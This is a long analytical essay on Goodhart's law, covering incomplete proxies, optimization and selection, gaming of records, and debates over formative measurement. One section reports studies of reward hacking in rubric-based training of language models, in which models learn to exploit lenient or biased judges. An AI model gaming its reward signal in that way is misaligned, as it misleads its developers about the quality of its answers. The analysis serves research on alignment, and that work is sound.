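Charlie Steiner, who has written a series of forum posts on how AI systems might learn human values, denies that people have a single set of "True Values" to compare a proxy with. To infer what a person wants, an observer has to decide what counts as the person, which circumstances to study her in, what to do when she says different things at different times, and how to extend her wishes to situations she has never faced. According to Steiner, no single way of making these decisions is the correct one, and different ways give different answers.

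Steiner still thinks that Goodhart's law describes something real. *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the series, grants that most familiar examples involve people who are plainly wrong about what optimizing a proxy will lead to, and that assuming True Values works well for those cases. In one such story, a Soviet factory was rewarded for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny, useless ones. It is clear without a theory of value that the planners didn't want them. For harder cases, Steiner wants a relative version of the law, in which making the world extremely good on one interpretation of human values often makes it bad on others.

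If Steiner is right, the dissolving argument also has a problem. Its first and third premises assume a complete list of components and a right set of weights. Without a single set of true values, an optimizer can satisfy those premises only under an interpretation somebody has chosen, so the composite is again partly stipulated.

A commenter on the series replied that Steiner's list of decisions shows how hard it is to infer a person's values, but doesn't rule out a good description of them. That is correct as far as it goes. The commenter also argued that Goodhart's law is best understood as an impossibility result, which shows that proxies are dangerous even in the best case, where true values exist. If there are none, the commenter said, the difficulty gets worse, or at least changes. This second argument is less secure, because without any standard it is unclear what "worse" would mean.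 Steiner responded that the big question is how to define misalignment formally without assuming a unique standard.

Part of the answer may be that people can recognize a failure without agreeing on a single standard. Neth gives a condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually leaves things worse than at the start. The condition requires only a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, which may have gaps.

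In the running example, suppose several interpreters disagree about the weight w on health, with the remaining 1 − w on friendship. An optimizer moves the person from health 5 and friendship 8 to health 10 and friendship 0. The value of her life was 8 − 3w and is now 10w, so it fell if w is below about 0.62. So interpreters whose weights range from 0.2 to 0.6 can all agree that the optimizer made her life worse.

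The dissolving argument needs much more agreement than this. Its conclusion is that the optimizer never goes wrong, which is true only if P ranks every pair of available outcomes correctly. These interpreters disagree about many pairs. For example, training alone every evening improves her life by 0.2 if w is 0.6 and worsens it by 0.6 if w is 0.2.

### Specifying the variables

Another contributor to the forum discussions has argued that Goodhart failures are simply failures to specify all the relevant variables. Suppose a café optimizes a picture of a burger until it looks irresistible, and customers then complain about the taste. On this view, it makes no sense to blame Goodhart's law, because taste was never part of the task. Similarly, an employer who pays staff for each car sold may find them selling cars at a loss, and should have rewarded profit as well. The contributor proposes replacing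 the word "good" with a list of variables, and imagining horrifying outcomes in advance to work out which variables to include.

This advice restates the first premise of the dissolving argument, and it is good advice when the missing variable is easy to name and measure, as profit is. One reply was that being able to name a variable does not mean one can measure it. A photo-sharing site can reward food that looks good but cannot measure how it tastes. A coffee chain can measure taste, but if it relies on professional tasters, its coffee will end up suiting them slightly better than it suits the public.

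Another reply was that people have been trying to define "good" for thousands of years. They might agree on the first nine variables and still be surprised by the 184th, when it interacts with two others that nobody had needed to notice before. A list of 184 variables has 16,836 pairs that might interact, so even a complete list would leave most of the rule for combining them unspecified. After a failure, people can usually name a variable that should have been on the list, but it had to be there before the optimization began.

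## What happens when a component is left out

On the reflective reading, indicators are interchangeable, as Edwards puts it, so leaving one out only makes the optimizer slightly less precise. For example, dropping one of nine equally noisy questions lowers the expected value of people with an average score of 3 from 2.70 to 2.67.

On the composite reading, the missing indicator is part of value. Suppose an optimizer's list is incomplete because it contains health but not friendship. Friendship still adds 0.4 per unit to the value of a life, but its contribution is now in the disturbance term, which the optimizer ignores. The optimizer is indifferent between exercise at home before work and the year at the remote clinic, because both add one unit of health. It would also give up any amount of friendship for the smallest gain in health.

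### Components that compete for resources

An optimizer that ignores friendship has no reason to reduce it unless doing so helps it raise something on its list. In the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), reducing an omitted component always helps in this way, because all the components draw on the same limited resources.

The model describes the state of the world by a list of numbers, one for each component of value (called attributes in the paper). Value rises whenever one component rises and the others stay the same, but it doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Each state also has a cost, which rises with every component, and only states whose cost is within a fixed budget are possible. Each component also has a minimum.

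A person wants value to be high but can only change the world through a machine. She gives the machine a proxy that covers some of the components and rises with each of them. The machine then moves the world gradually through possible states until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route it takes. The machine acts on the components themselves and measures them perfectly, so any loss of value comes from what the proxy leaves out.

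The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Value is the sum of four components: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four components at 100.

The best possible state has all four components at 5, which uses the whole budget (4 × 25 = 100) and gives a value of 20. Suppose the system starts there, and its designers tell it to maximize revenue plus engagement quality because the other two components are hard to measure. If diversity and well-being can fall to 0, the system maximizes this proxy by raising revenue and engagement quality to about 7.07 each, at which point their squares use the whole budget. The proxy rises from 10 to about 14.1, while value falls from 20 to about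 14.1.

An incomplete proxy can also do good at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start their system with a chronological or random feed that has plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose those two components start at 7 and the other two at 1, and the system takes resources equally from diversity and well-being:

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
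| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Value rises until the proxy reaches 10 and then falls. The last step has by far the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by about 0.14 while lowering value by about 1.86.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this pattern using the *sensitivity* of each component, which is roughly how much value the system adds by putting a small amount of the budget into that component. In this example, a component at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity about 0.07, so moving resources from diversity to revenue increases value. The sensitivities are equal when all four components are at 5. Beyond that point, such moves reduce value but still raise the proxy.

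### The two theorems

In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every component omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a component that the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy score. The theorem doesn't show that value falls, and they point out that the final state may not be bad.

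The second theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be as large as you like. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is undesirable or needs more resources than are available. (Formally, for any given value, the states that stay within the resource limit and have at least that value form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the floors.) Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any level of value, however low, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes value down to that level or below if an omitted component has a low enough floor. Without the condition, this guarantee fails for at least some proxies.

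Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their recommendation example meets this theorem's conditions, but that appears to be a slip. The square of −3 is the same as the square of 3, so pushing well-being below 0 uses up resources instead of freeing them. With this proxy, value never ends up below 14.1.

An example from Neth shows the unlimited loss better. Value is happiness plus beauty, the proxy is happiness alone, and a state is possible if 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty is at most 20. If beauty can't fall below 0, the optimizer raises happiness to about 4.25, and value is also about 4.25. If beauty can fall as far as −10, the optimizer lowers it to −10, which raises happiness to about 4.32 and reduces value to about −5.7. The optimizer gives up ten units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness, and it would give up more if beauty could fall further.

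Neth has two objections to the second theorem. First, the theorem doesn't show that optimization makes things worse in any particular case, because the floors may be high. If happiness and beauty both start at 2 and beauty can't fall below 0, optimization raises value from 4 to 4.25. Second, the theorem's condition rules out any value function with a worst possible level, although leaving out a component can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

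Neth therefore proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted component is above its floor now, and that every possible state with that component at its floor is worse than the present one. By the first theorem, if this condition holds, an optimizer that settles on a final state makes things worse. The recommendation system meets the condition when all four components start at 5, because the highest possible value without any community well-being is about 17.3. But Actual Balance isn't necessary for harm. When value starts at 16, the system doesn't meet the condition, yet value still falls to 14.1 because the system drives two components to their floors instead of one.

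The size of the loss depends on the comparison. Starting from 16, optimizing the proxy loses about 1.9 units of value compared with doing nothing, and about 5.9 compared with the best possible state. Neth uses the second figure to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. Here, the designers should be willing to give up as much as 5.9 units of value to find out and optimize what they really care about. Adding diversity and well-being to the proxy would remove the loss from omission. But *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that a proxy covering every component can still do badly if it trades them off wrongly.

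### When an omission does no harm

The first theorem depends on the system being able to move resources from omitted components to listed ones. Suppose instead that revenue and quality share one budget of 50, while diversity and well-being share another. If the first pair starts at 1 each and the second at 5 each, the system raises revenue and quality to 5, and value rises from 12 to 20. Lowering diversity would not raise the proxy, but the system has no reason to protect diversity either, so it could still do damage by accident.

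Producing a listed component may also produce an omitted one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adapts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to an economy run by an AI that maximizes consumption of one good and ignores another that people need to survive, such as fresh water or oxygen. The AI reduces the ignored good to its minimum, typically zero. But if nobody can yet produce the first good without the second, the omission does no harm until someone discovers how to make one without the other. A long record of good results with an incomplete proxy is therefore weak evidence that the proxy will remain safe once the optimizer has new abilities.

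In other cases, the omitted component isn't worth the resources it uses. Neth gives an example in which value is x + 2y, the sum of x and y can be at most 5, and the proxy is y alone. Moving a unit of resources from x to y loses 1 unit of value and gains 2, so even an optimizer with the complete list of components would reduce x to its minimum.

Optimizing an incomplete proxy can also increase value when value is low to begin with. If all four components of the recommendation system start at 1, optimizing revenue and quality raises value from 4 to 14.1, even though it eliminates diversity and well-being.

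### Two remedies and their assumptions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. In the first, the machine must keep every omitted component at its starting level, and the proxy is the value of the whole world given those levels. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in value. They admit that it is hard to hold constant a large number of things that nobody has listed. The restriction can also prevent useful trades. In the example that starts at 16, diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units in the budget, so holding them constant leaves nothing to gain.

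In the second remedy, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either updates the proxy or switches the machine off. Checking isn't enough by itself, because between checks the machine might destroy a great deal of an omitted component for a tiny gain in the proxy, and only switching it off immediately would rule this out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning it reduces omitted components only to free resources for listed ones.

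With an efficient machine, the person can guarantee small improvements by choosing a proxy that covers the components to which value is most sensitive. In the example that starts at 16, she should list revenue and quality until all four components reach 5, and then stop. This assumes she knows how sensitive value is to each component, including those outside the current proxy. The machine must also change the world slowly enough for her to react, and it must not stop her from updating the proxy.

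Either remedy alone can stop short of the best state. Combining them reaches it if value and cost both have suitably diminishing returns. At each check, the person lists the most and least sensitive components, and the machine trades between them while holding everything else constant. The combination requires the assumptions of both remedies.

Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, so they are unlikely to know all the sensitivities. A less demanding approach is to optimize one proxy and stop when value starts to fall, which requires knowing only whether value is rising or falling. In the table above, a person using this approach would stop soon after the proxy passed 10. But some harms take time to appear, and value can also fall for reasons unrelated to the optimizer.

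*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a more general case for limiting optimization. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. A proxy with much less information can still improve on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

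### Choosing among existing cases

An optimizer that only selects among existing cases doesn't take resources away from anything. It can still choose badly if the cases with the highest proxy scores have little of what the proxy omits.

The goal is again G = M + X, where M is now the total contribution of the listed components and X that of the omitted ones. If the optimizer picks cases in which M is above some threshold, the result depends on what happens to the average of X as the threshold rises. The categories of Majka and El-Mhamdi correspond to different behavior of this omitted part:

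| As selection gets stricter, the average omitted part | The average goal | Form of Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | rises as fast as the proxy | benign at worst |
| falls by a quarter of each rise in the proxy | rises three quarters as fast | benign at worst |
| falls as fast as the proxy rises | levels off | weak |
| falls faster than the proxy rises | falls | weak, or strong if the goal falls to its minimum |

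The first row applies whenever the omitted component is independent of the proxy, even if the component has very heavy tails. Because an omitted component isn't part of the proxy, as the error in a reflective score is, selecting for a high proxy doesn't select for extreme values of the component unless the two are related.

When the discrepancy is instead an error that is independent of the goal, the result depends on how heavy the error's tail is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* takes a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and adds different kinds of error. With exponentially distributed errors that average 0.1, the average goal among the selected cases levels off at about 0.9 as selection gets stricter. If the errors average 1, it levels off at about 0.58, not much better than the 0.5 from picking at random. With power-law errors, the average goal first rises,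 then falls back to 0.5.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) tested this by picking the candidate with the highest proxy score from groups of up to 512. With bell-curve errors, the chosen candidate's true value never fell as the groups grew. With the four heaviest-tailed kinds of error, it fell at every level of correlation tested. With another kind, which had only slightly heavy tails, it did not fall in groups of up to 512, although the theory predicts that it would in larger groups. A test with too few candidates can therefore make an unsafe proxy look safe.

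Selection can do more harm when the discrepancy depends on the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, lighter tails surprisingly make the goal fall faster. Doubling a high threshold cuts the average goal to about a quarter of its value with one fairly heavy tail, and to about a sixteenth with a lighter one. When the tail is lighter, a huge discrepancy is likely only if the goal is extremely small, so selecting for huge discrepancies favors cases where the goal is smaller.

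Leaving out a component may do unlimited harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs a case in which the average value of the goal falls without bound as selection gets stricter, even though the measure's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. The errors have heavier tails where the goal's value is lower, so the highest scores come from the worst cases.

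Limited resources are a likely source of this kind of dependence when a component is left out. Suppose a company chooses among existing content feeds by their revenue and quality, instead of changing one. If every feed uses the whole budget of 100, the feed with the highest possible revenue and quality has no diversity or well-being, and the company picks that feed, with a value of 14.1, over one with a value of 20. If most feeds leave much of the budget unused, a feed with high revenue and quality may also have plenty of diversity and well-being.

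A small simulation in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that choosing the option with the highest proxy score can give a very poor result even when the proxy correlates strongly with the goal. The simulated recommendation algorithms changed their users' tastes, and the proxy underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The best algorithm scored 56,539 on the goal, but the one with the highest proxy score reached only 986. The simulation is too simple to show how often this happens in practice.

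Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong form is plausibly the default under heavy optimization, because milder outcomes require narrow conditions. That seems too pessimistic about selection, since an omitted component does no harm if it is unrelated to the proxy, whatever the shape of its tails. The argument is more convincing for an optimizer that acts on the world, because such an optimizer can take resources from omitted components that were unrelated to the proxy before it started.

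## Components of value and the records taken of them

Real optimizers usually work from records, unlike the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A health ministry sees survey answers and hospital statistics, and a company that trains a chatbot sees ratings of the chatbot's answers. The second premise of the dissolving argument, that the optimizer acts on components and not on records of them, is therefore often false.

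Writing on formative measurement tends to blur the difference between a component and the record of it. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* objects to the common claim that a formative indicator causes the quantity. For example, going without food makes a person hungry, but the number of hours a researcher writes down does not. The paper allows that the loose wording may be harmless when the gap between the record and what it records is small. But an optimizer rewarded for the record may widen that gap.

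### A formative level above a reflective one

Suppose value consists of health and friendship again, this time with equal weights, and that someone keeps a record of each:

value = 0.5 × health + 0.5 × friendship

health record = health + error

friendship record = friendship + error

The first equation is formative and the other two are reflective, with loadings of 1. An optimizer that has only the records maximizes 0.5 × health record + 0.5 × friendship record. This score equals value plus half of each error, so it can differ from value even though the list of components is complete and the weights are right. A gain in health is a gain in value, so causal Goodhart occurs only between the records and the components, where raising a record doesn't raise the component it measures.

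Adding components doesn't average the errors away. If the components are independent of one another and each varies as much as its record's error, then half of a high score's lead over the average is error, whether there are two components or a hundred. Taking several records of each component would help only an optimizer that selects among options.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose a city program has ten units of effort to spend on one resident to maximize this score. With each unit, the program can raise her health by 1, which also raises her health record. Or it can raise her friendship record by 3 without changing her friendships, for example by coaching her to list acquaintances as close friends.

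| How the program spends its effort | Change in health | Change in friendship record | Change in score | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on health | +10 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Half on each | +5 | +15 | +10 | +2.5 |
| All on the friendship record | 0 | +30 | +15 | 0 |

A unit of effort put into health adds 0.5 to the score, and a unit put into the friendship record adds 1.5. The program therefore puts all ten units into the record, and her life gets no better. A limit on the record would help. If the record started at 4 and could not go above 10, two units would fill it, and the program would put the other eight into health as long as her health could still improve.

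Different weights would also help. The program puts its effort into health if the weight on health is more than three times the weight on the friendship record, which means above 0.75 if the weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, all ten units go into health and value rises by 5. But health and friendship still contribute equally to value, so the designers would be giving the program weights they know are wrong to make up for a record that is easy to falsify.

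No weights would lead the program to spend anything on friendship alone. Suppose one unit of honest effort raises her friendship and the record by 1 each. Coaching raises the record by the same amount with a third of a unit, so the program never has a reason to choose honest effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) prove a general version of this in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* In their model, someone divides limited effort among several activities, and an evaluator sees only the results, such as test scores. An activity gets no effort under any rule that rewards better results if other activities could produce results at least as good with less total effort. Replacing the weighted sum with another such rule would therefore not help.

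An activity has a better chance of being chosen if it improves several records at once. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a unit of studying raises both the test score and the homework score by 2, while a unit of cheating raises only one of them, by 3. Cheating is the faster way to raise either score alone, but raising both by 2 takes two thirds of a unit of cheating on each, or one and a third units in total. If the scores rise in proportion to effort, a student who wants the highest grade will study rather than cheat only if the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

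Suppose the city could also enroll the resident in a sports team, which raises both her health and her friendship by 0.8 per unit of effort. If the weight on health is between about 0.74 and 0.79, the program puts all its effort into the team, and value rises by 8. If the weights are equal, as they are in value itself, the program goes back to coaching. The designers can find this narrow range only if they know how much each activity, including the dishonest ones, raises each record. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows this.

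### Composites of goods and composites of ratings

In this example, value consists of goods such as friendship. Coaching the resident adds nothing to the value of her life because she has no more friends than before. The program fails, but the formative reading correctly implies that it does.

In another version of the formative reading, value consists of ratings, votes or clicks. An optimizer can observe these directly, so the component and its record are the same thing, and the second premise seems to be automatically true. But then manipulating the rater counts as an improvement. If the value of a woman's life is the score out of ten that she gives it, an interviewer who flatters her into raising the score from 6 to 9 has improved her life by 3 points, as much as curing an illness would if it raised the score by the same amount.

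Many people would take this as a refutation, because this version implies that the flattery greatly improved her life, and it did not. A defender could reply that this only appeals to intuition, but ratings also seem to be the wrong kind of thing for value to consist of. A rating is a judgment about something, and the person who makes it can be mistaken. Suppose she misreads the scale and ticks 1, thinking it is the best score. If her rating is the value of her life, her life is now terrible. She would say that she had made a mistake, which makes sense only if there was something she could have rated correctly.

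People think about other ratings this way too. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a website that ranks restaurants by their reviews and their number of visitors. A restaurant can pay people to write good reviews or check in at its address. Diners who found out would not conclude that the food had improved.

The flattery may have improved the woman's life a little, because it pleased her. In that case, her pleasure is the component of value, and the score is a record of it. An interviewer who raised the score without pleasing her would not have improved her life.

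Counting only informed or uninfluenced approval is more promising. This is the rating she would give if she understood the question and knew the relevant facts, and if nobody was trying to change her answer. The 9 does not count if she would withdraw it after learning why the interviewer was so charming. This approach also removes the problem of the misread scale.

This answer requires distinguishing between informing people and influencing them. A doctor who explains a diagnosis may change a patient's rating of her life, and so may a friend who talks her out of despair. Excluding all influence would exclude these cases, but allowing some requires a standard for good influence, which is hard to state without saying what is good for the patient.

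The line is even harder to draw if the optimizer has been running for a long time. Maier and colleagues point out that a recommendation system changes its users' behavior, and that this effect grows with the system's power to change its surroundings. After ten years with such a system, a user may have no opinions left that it hasn't influenced. The system's designers could use the opinions she held before it arrived, but those would leave out everything she has learned since.

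Nobody can observe fully informed approval directly, either. The ratings people give are records of it, with errors caused by ignorance, mood and flattery, so an optimizer that maximizes the ratings it receives is again maximizing records. Counting only informed approval probably does rescue this version as an account of value, but an optimizer can then no longer observe the components themselves, which was what made the version attractive.

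### Models trained on rubrics

Developers can automatically check a language model's answer to a mathematics problem, but not its medical advice. For answers that can't be checked automatically, many researchers now use rubrics. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to a particular question and gives each one a weight. The criteria might include naming three symptoms or telling the user to see a doctor. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria marked as met. Training then adjusts the first model towards answers that receive higher rewards.

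This setup closely resembles the two-level model. The criteria are supposed to make up the quality of an answer, as components make up value, and the judge's marks are records of whether the answer meets them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined the two levels separately. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. To test the judge, they had a panel of three leading models from different companies mark the same answers against the same criteria. The criteria and weights were identical, so any difference between the judge's reward and the panel's comes from the records.

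With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward rose much less and then leveled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the whole panel rejected 39 percent of these at the first check and 65 percent later in training. In science, the share rose from 63 to 75 percent. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

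The weak judge would have looked adequate before training. It agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of the medical criteria when marking the untrained model's answers. Its mistakes were fairly ordinary, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement or giving credit for a claim that the answer only implied. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but made about a seventh as many.

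Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On a set of hard medical questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent, while a stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. If the training judge were only lenient by a fixed amount, its score would have risen and fallen with the stronger judge's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed.

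A controlled experiment avoids some of this uncertainty. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, the same form as the lower level of the model. They then added a known bias by giving a bonus to answers with a particular feature, such as self-praise. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without the bonus raised this to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Only the bonus differed between the two training runs, so the gap in scores is good evidence that an error in the record can cause a loss of quality.

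In two of the eight combinations of bias and task, the model never learned to exploit the bonus. In the other six, exploitation usually began sooner if the rewarded feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. A correlation between error and quality may therefore help a model learn to exploit the error, even though it would make the record look more trustworthy.

Better records reduce the problem, but combining several judges does not always improve the record. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same rubrics with five different judges and got substantially different results. A plain average of the judges' scores did no better than the best single judge. A likely reason is that the judges shared errors, which averaging cannot remove. The researchers did get better results than with any single judge when they gave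 more weight to confident judges and ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed.

Yang and colleagues left a random subset of the criteria out of the reward at each training step, so that no single exploit would always be rewarded. In science, leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 percent, but the score still fell about 16 points from its peak.

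### A reliable judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues' other comparison concerns the upper level. They had the panel of three models compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel favored the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when it used the rubrics, but favored the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it judged without them.

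On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. Their length grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9 percent for avoiding errors or unwanted material. The most likely explanation is that the rubrics largely left out accuracy and brevity, so the dissolving argument's first premise did not hold. A perfect judge would not have corrected that omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes a similar reversal mainly to adding up the criteria.

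These figures are limited because the panel consists of language models, which may share preferences that patients and doctors lack, and because Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each condition. The same medical model's overall rating also fell less on HealthBench's questions, by only 0.24.

Training on rubrics can also improve quality. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Their reward combined a rubric with an automatic check on whether the new query found passages containing the answer. Retrieval was up to about 6 percent better than with pass-or-fail rewards. This is modest evidence because the reward itself measured retrieval.

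The best evidence comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), because it includes human judgments. The researchers trained a model to write research plans of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the original model judged the plans using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared the two models' plans for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of the comparisons, and its average score was 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the original model. However, they found the trained model's plans less feasible and somewhat less clear.

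Even here, the record eventually stopped tracking quality. After about step 120, the judge's score for the plans kept rising but a stronger model's score did not, and later plans contained more unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. They could do this because they had a stronger model to check the judge. They note that developers training the most capable models would have no such model and would need human experts instead.

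## How the weights are chosen, and in what sense they are arbitrary

Every criterion in a rubric has a weight that a person or a model chose. A composite of health and friendship needs weights too, and the dissolving argument works only if the optimizer has the right ones. No amount of data on the components alone is enough to find them.

### Why the components do not fix their own weights

The correlations among reflective indicators determine their loadings. If three standardized indicators have independent errors, each correlation is the product of two loadings. Suppose A correlates 0.56 with B and 0.48 with C, and B correlates 0.42 with C. The square of A's loading is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so A's loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C.

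Nothing like this works for a formative quantity. Suppose a researcher knows the exact health and friendship of everyone in a country. The weights might be 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.1 and 0.9. Both pairs fit all the data, because the weights determine how health and friendship combine into value, and value isn't in the data. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) point out in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators “Measurement Models” Implies More Than They Can Deliver* that even data on a whole population would leave infinitely many ways to combine the same indicators. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that the data can't narrow the model's unknown numbers to a single set. Measuring more components doesn't help, since each one adds another unknown weight.

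The usual solution is to add measures that the quantity causes, called reflective measures. Edwards says at least two are needed, and the quantity must cause them directly or indirectly. For example, suppose that value affects both a satisfaction rating and a daily mood rating, that health and friendship are standardized and uncorrelated, and that all the errors are independent.

V has no natural unit, so let one unit be the amount that raises satisfaction by one point. Each component's weight is then its covariance with satisfaction, say 0.6 for health and 0.4 for friendship. If their covariances with mood are half as large, 0.3 and 0.2, mood has a loading of 0.5. The covariance between the two ratings is 0.5 times the variance of V, so if it is 0.31, V has a variance of 0.62. The two components account for 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 of this variance, which leaves 0.10 for the disturbance term.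 With the satisfaction rating alone, the researcher could have found the weights but couldn't have told the disturbance apart from error in the rating.

In this example, health counts for one and a half times as much as friendship in every rating. The model requires this ratio to be the same across ratings because the components affect them only through V. If mood depended mainly on friendship and satisfaction mainly on health, no single pair of weights would fit both.

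### One name for several composites

When outcomes disagree like this, the weights depend on which outcomes the researcher includes. The sociologist David Heise noticed this problem in 1972. A formative quantity estimated this way is the combination of indicators that best predicts the outcome in that study, so its meaning comes from the outcome as much as from the indicators.

In *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, the philosopher Larroulet Philippi discusses a case from a 2013 book by Keith Markus and Denny Borsboom. One researcher uses income, education and similar indicators to predict life expectancy, and another uses the same indicators to predict happiness. Both researchers will call their composite socioeconomic status, but there is no reason to expect the two composites to be similar.

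Suppose the weights on income and education are 0.7 and 0.3 in the life-expectancy study, and the reverse in the happiness study. A plumber has an income one standard deviation above average and an average education. A librarian has an average income and an education one standard deviation above average. The plumber has higher status in the first study (0.7 against 0.3), and the librarian has higher status in the second.

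Markus and Borsboom's case is hypothetical, but Antonoplis (2022), in *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, gives real examples of income and education predicting opposite outcomes. In the 2016 US presidential election, people with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, while those with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. People with higher incomes also reported less stress, while those with more education reported more. A composite fitted to votes for Trump would probably give education a negative weight, so finishing college would lower a person's status score. Antonoplis also reviewed 152 psychology articles on socioeconomic status and found 147 different ways of measuring it. About 80 percent of the articles did not define it.

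Larroulet Philippi describes a test in which a composite makes sense as a single cause if all its components have the same effect on the outcome. Total cholesterol fails this test for heart disease. It combines HDL and LDL cholesterol, which affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising a patient's total cholesterol can't be predicted without knowing which kind went up. Socioeconomic status fails the test for the same reason.

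### The dispute over formative measurement

Methodologists disagree about whether these problems come from formative models as such. *Reconsidering Formative Measurement* (Howell, Breivik and Wilcox, 2007) treats interpretational confounding, in which the quantity a researcher estimates means something different from what she intended, as a particular danger for formative models. It advises researchers to choose reflective measures whenever possible.

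Bollen (2007) replied in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator* that the confounding doesn't occur in a correctly specified model, whatever the type of indicator. If the weight on education changes when happiness replaces life expectancy, something may be missing from the model. For example, education might make people happier in ways unrelated to their status, and the model would then need a separate path from education to happiness.

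Howell, Breivik and Wilcox answered in *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?* (2007) that researchers usually can't detect this kind of mistake in practice. The same name will then refer to different quantities in different studies, and results won't accumulate. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Bollen's claim is about what happens when the model is right, while the reply is about whether anyone can tell that it is.

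Edwards went further in 2011 and called on researchers to abandon formative models. One proposed alternative is to measure the overall quantity directly, for example by asking people how high they stand on the social ladder. But this can end up measuring a different quantity. Antonoplis cites research in which people took their spirituality, ethical values and health into account when placing themselves on such a ladder. Black Americans also placed themselves higher on average than White Americans did, despite having lower scores for education, employment and income.

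Bainter and Bollen (2014) then showed in a simulation that formative weights do stay the same across correctly specified models. Rhemtulla and colleagues accepted the result but concluded that if the effects are modeled correctly, they identify the quantity by themselves, so the formative indicators are superfluous for that purpose. In their view, the indicators may still be interesting as causes, but they don't measure anything.

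According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, a critical 2018 article, most authors had by then turned against formative measurement, with Bollen among the few exceptions. However, Kruasom still treats formative models as a legitimate family in 2026, while warning that formative indicators without effects may leave the weights undetermined.

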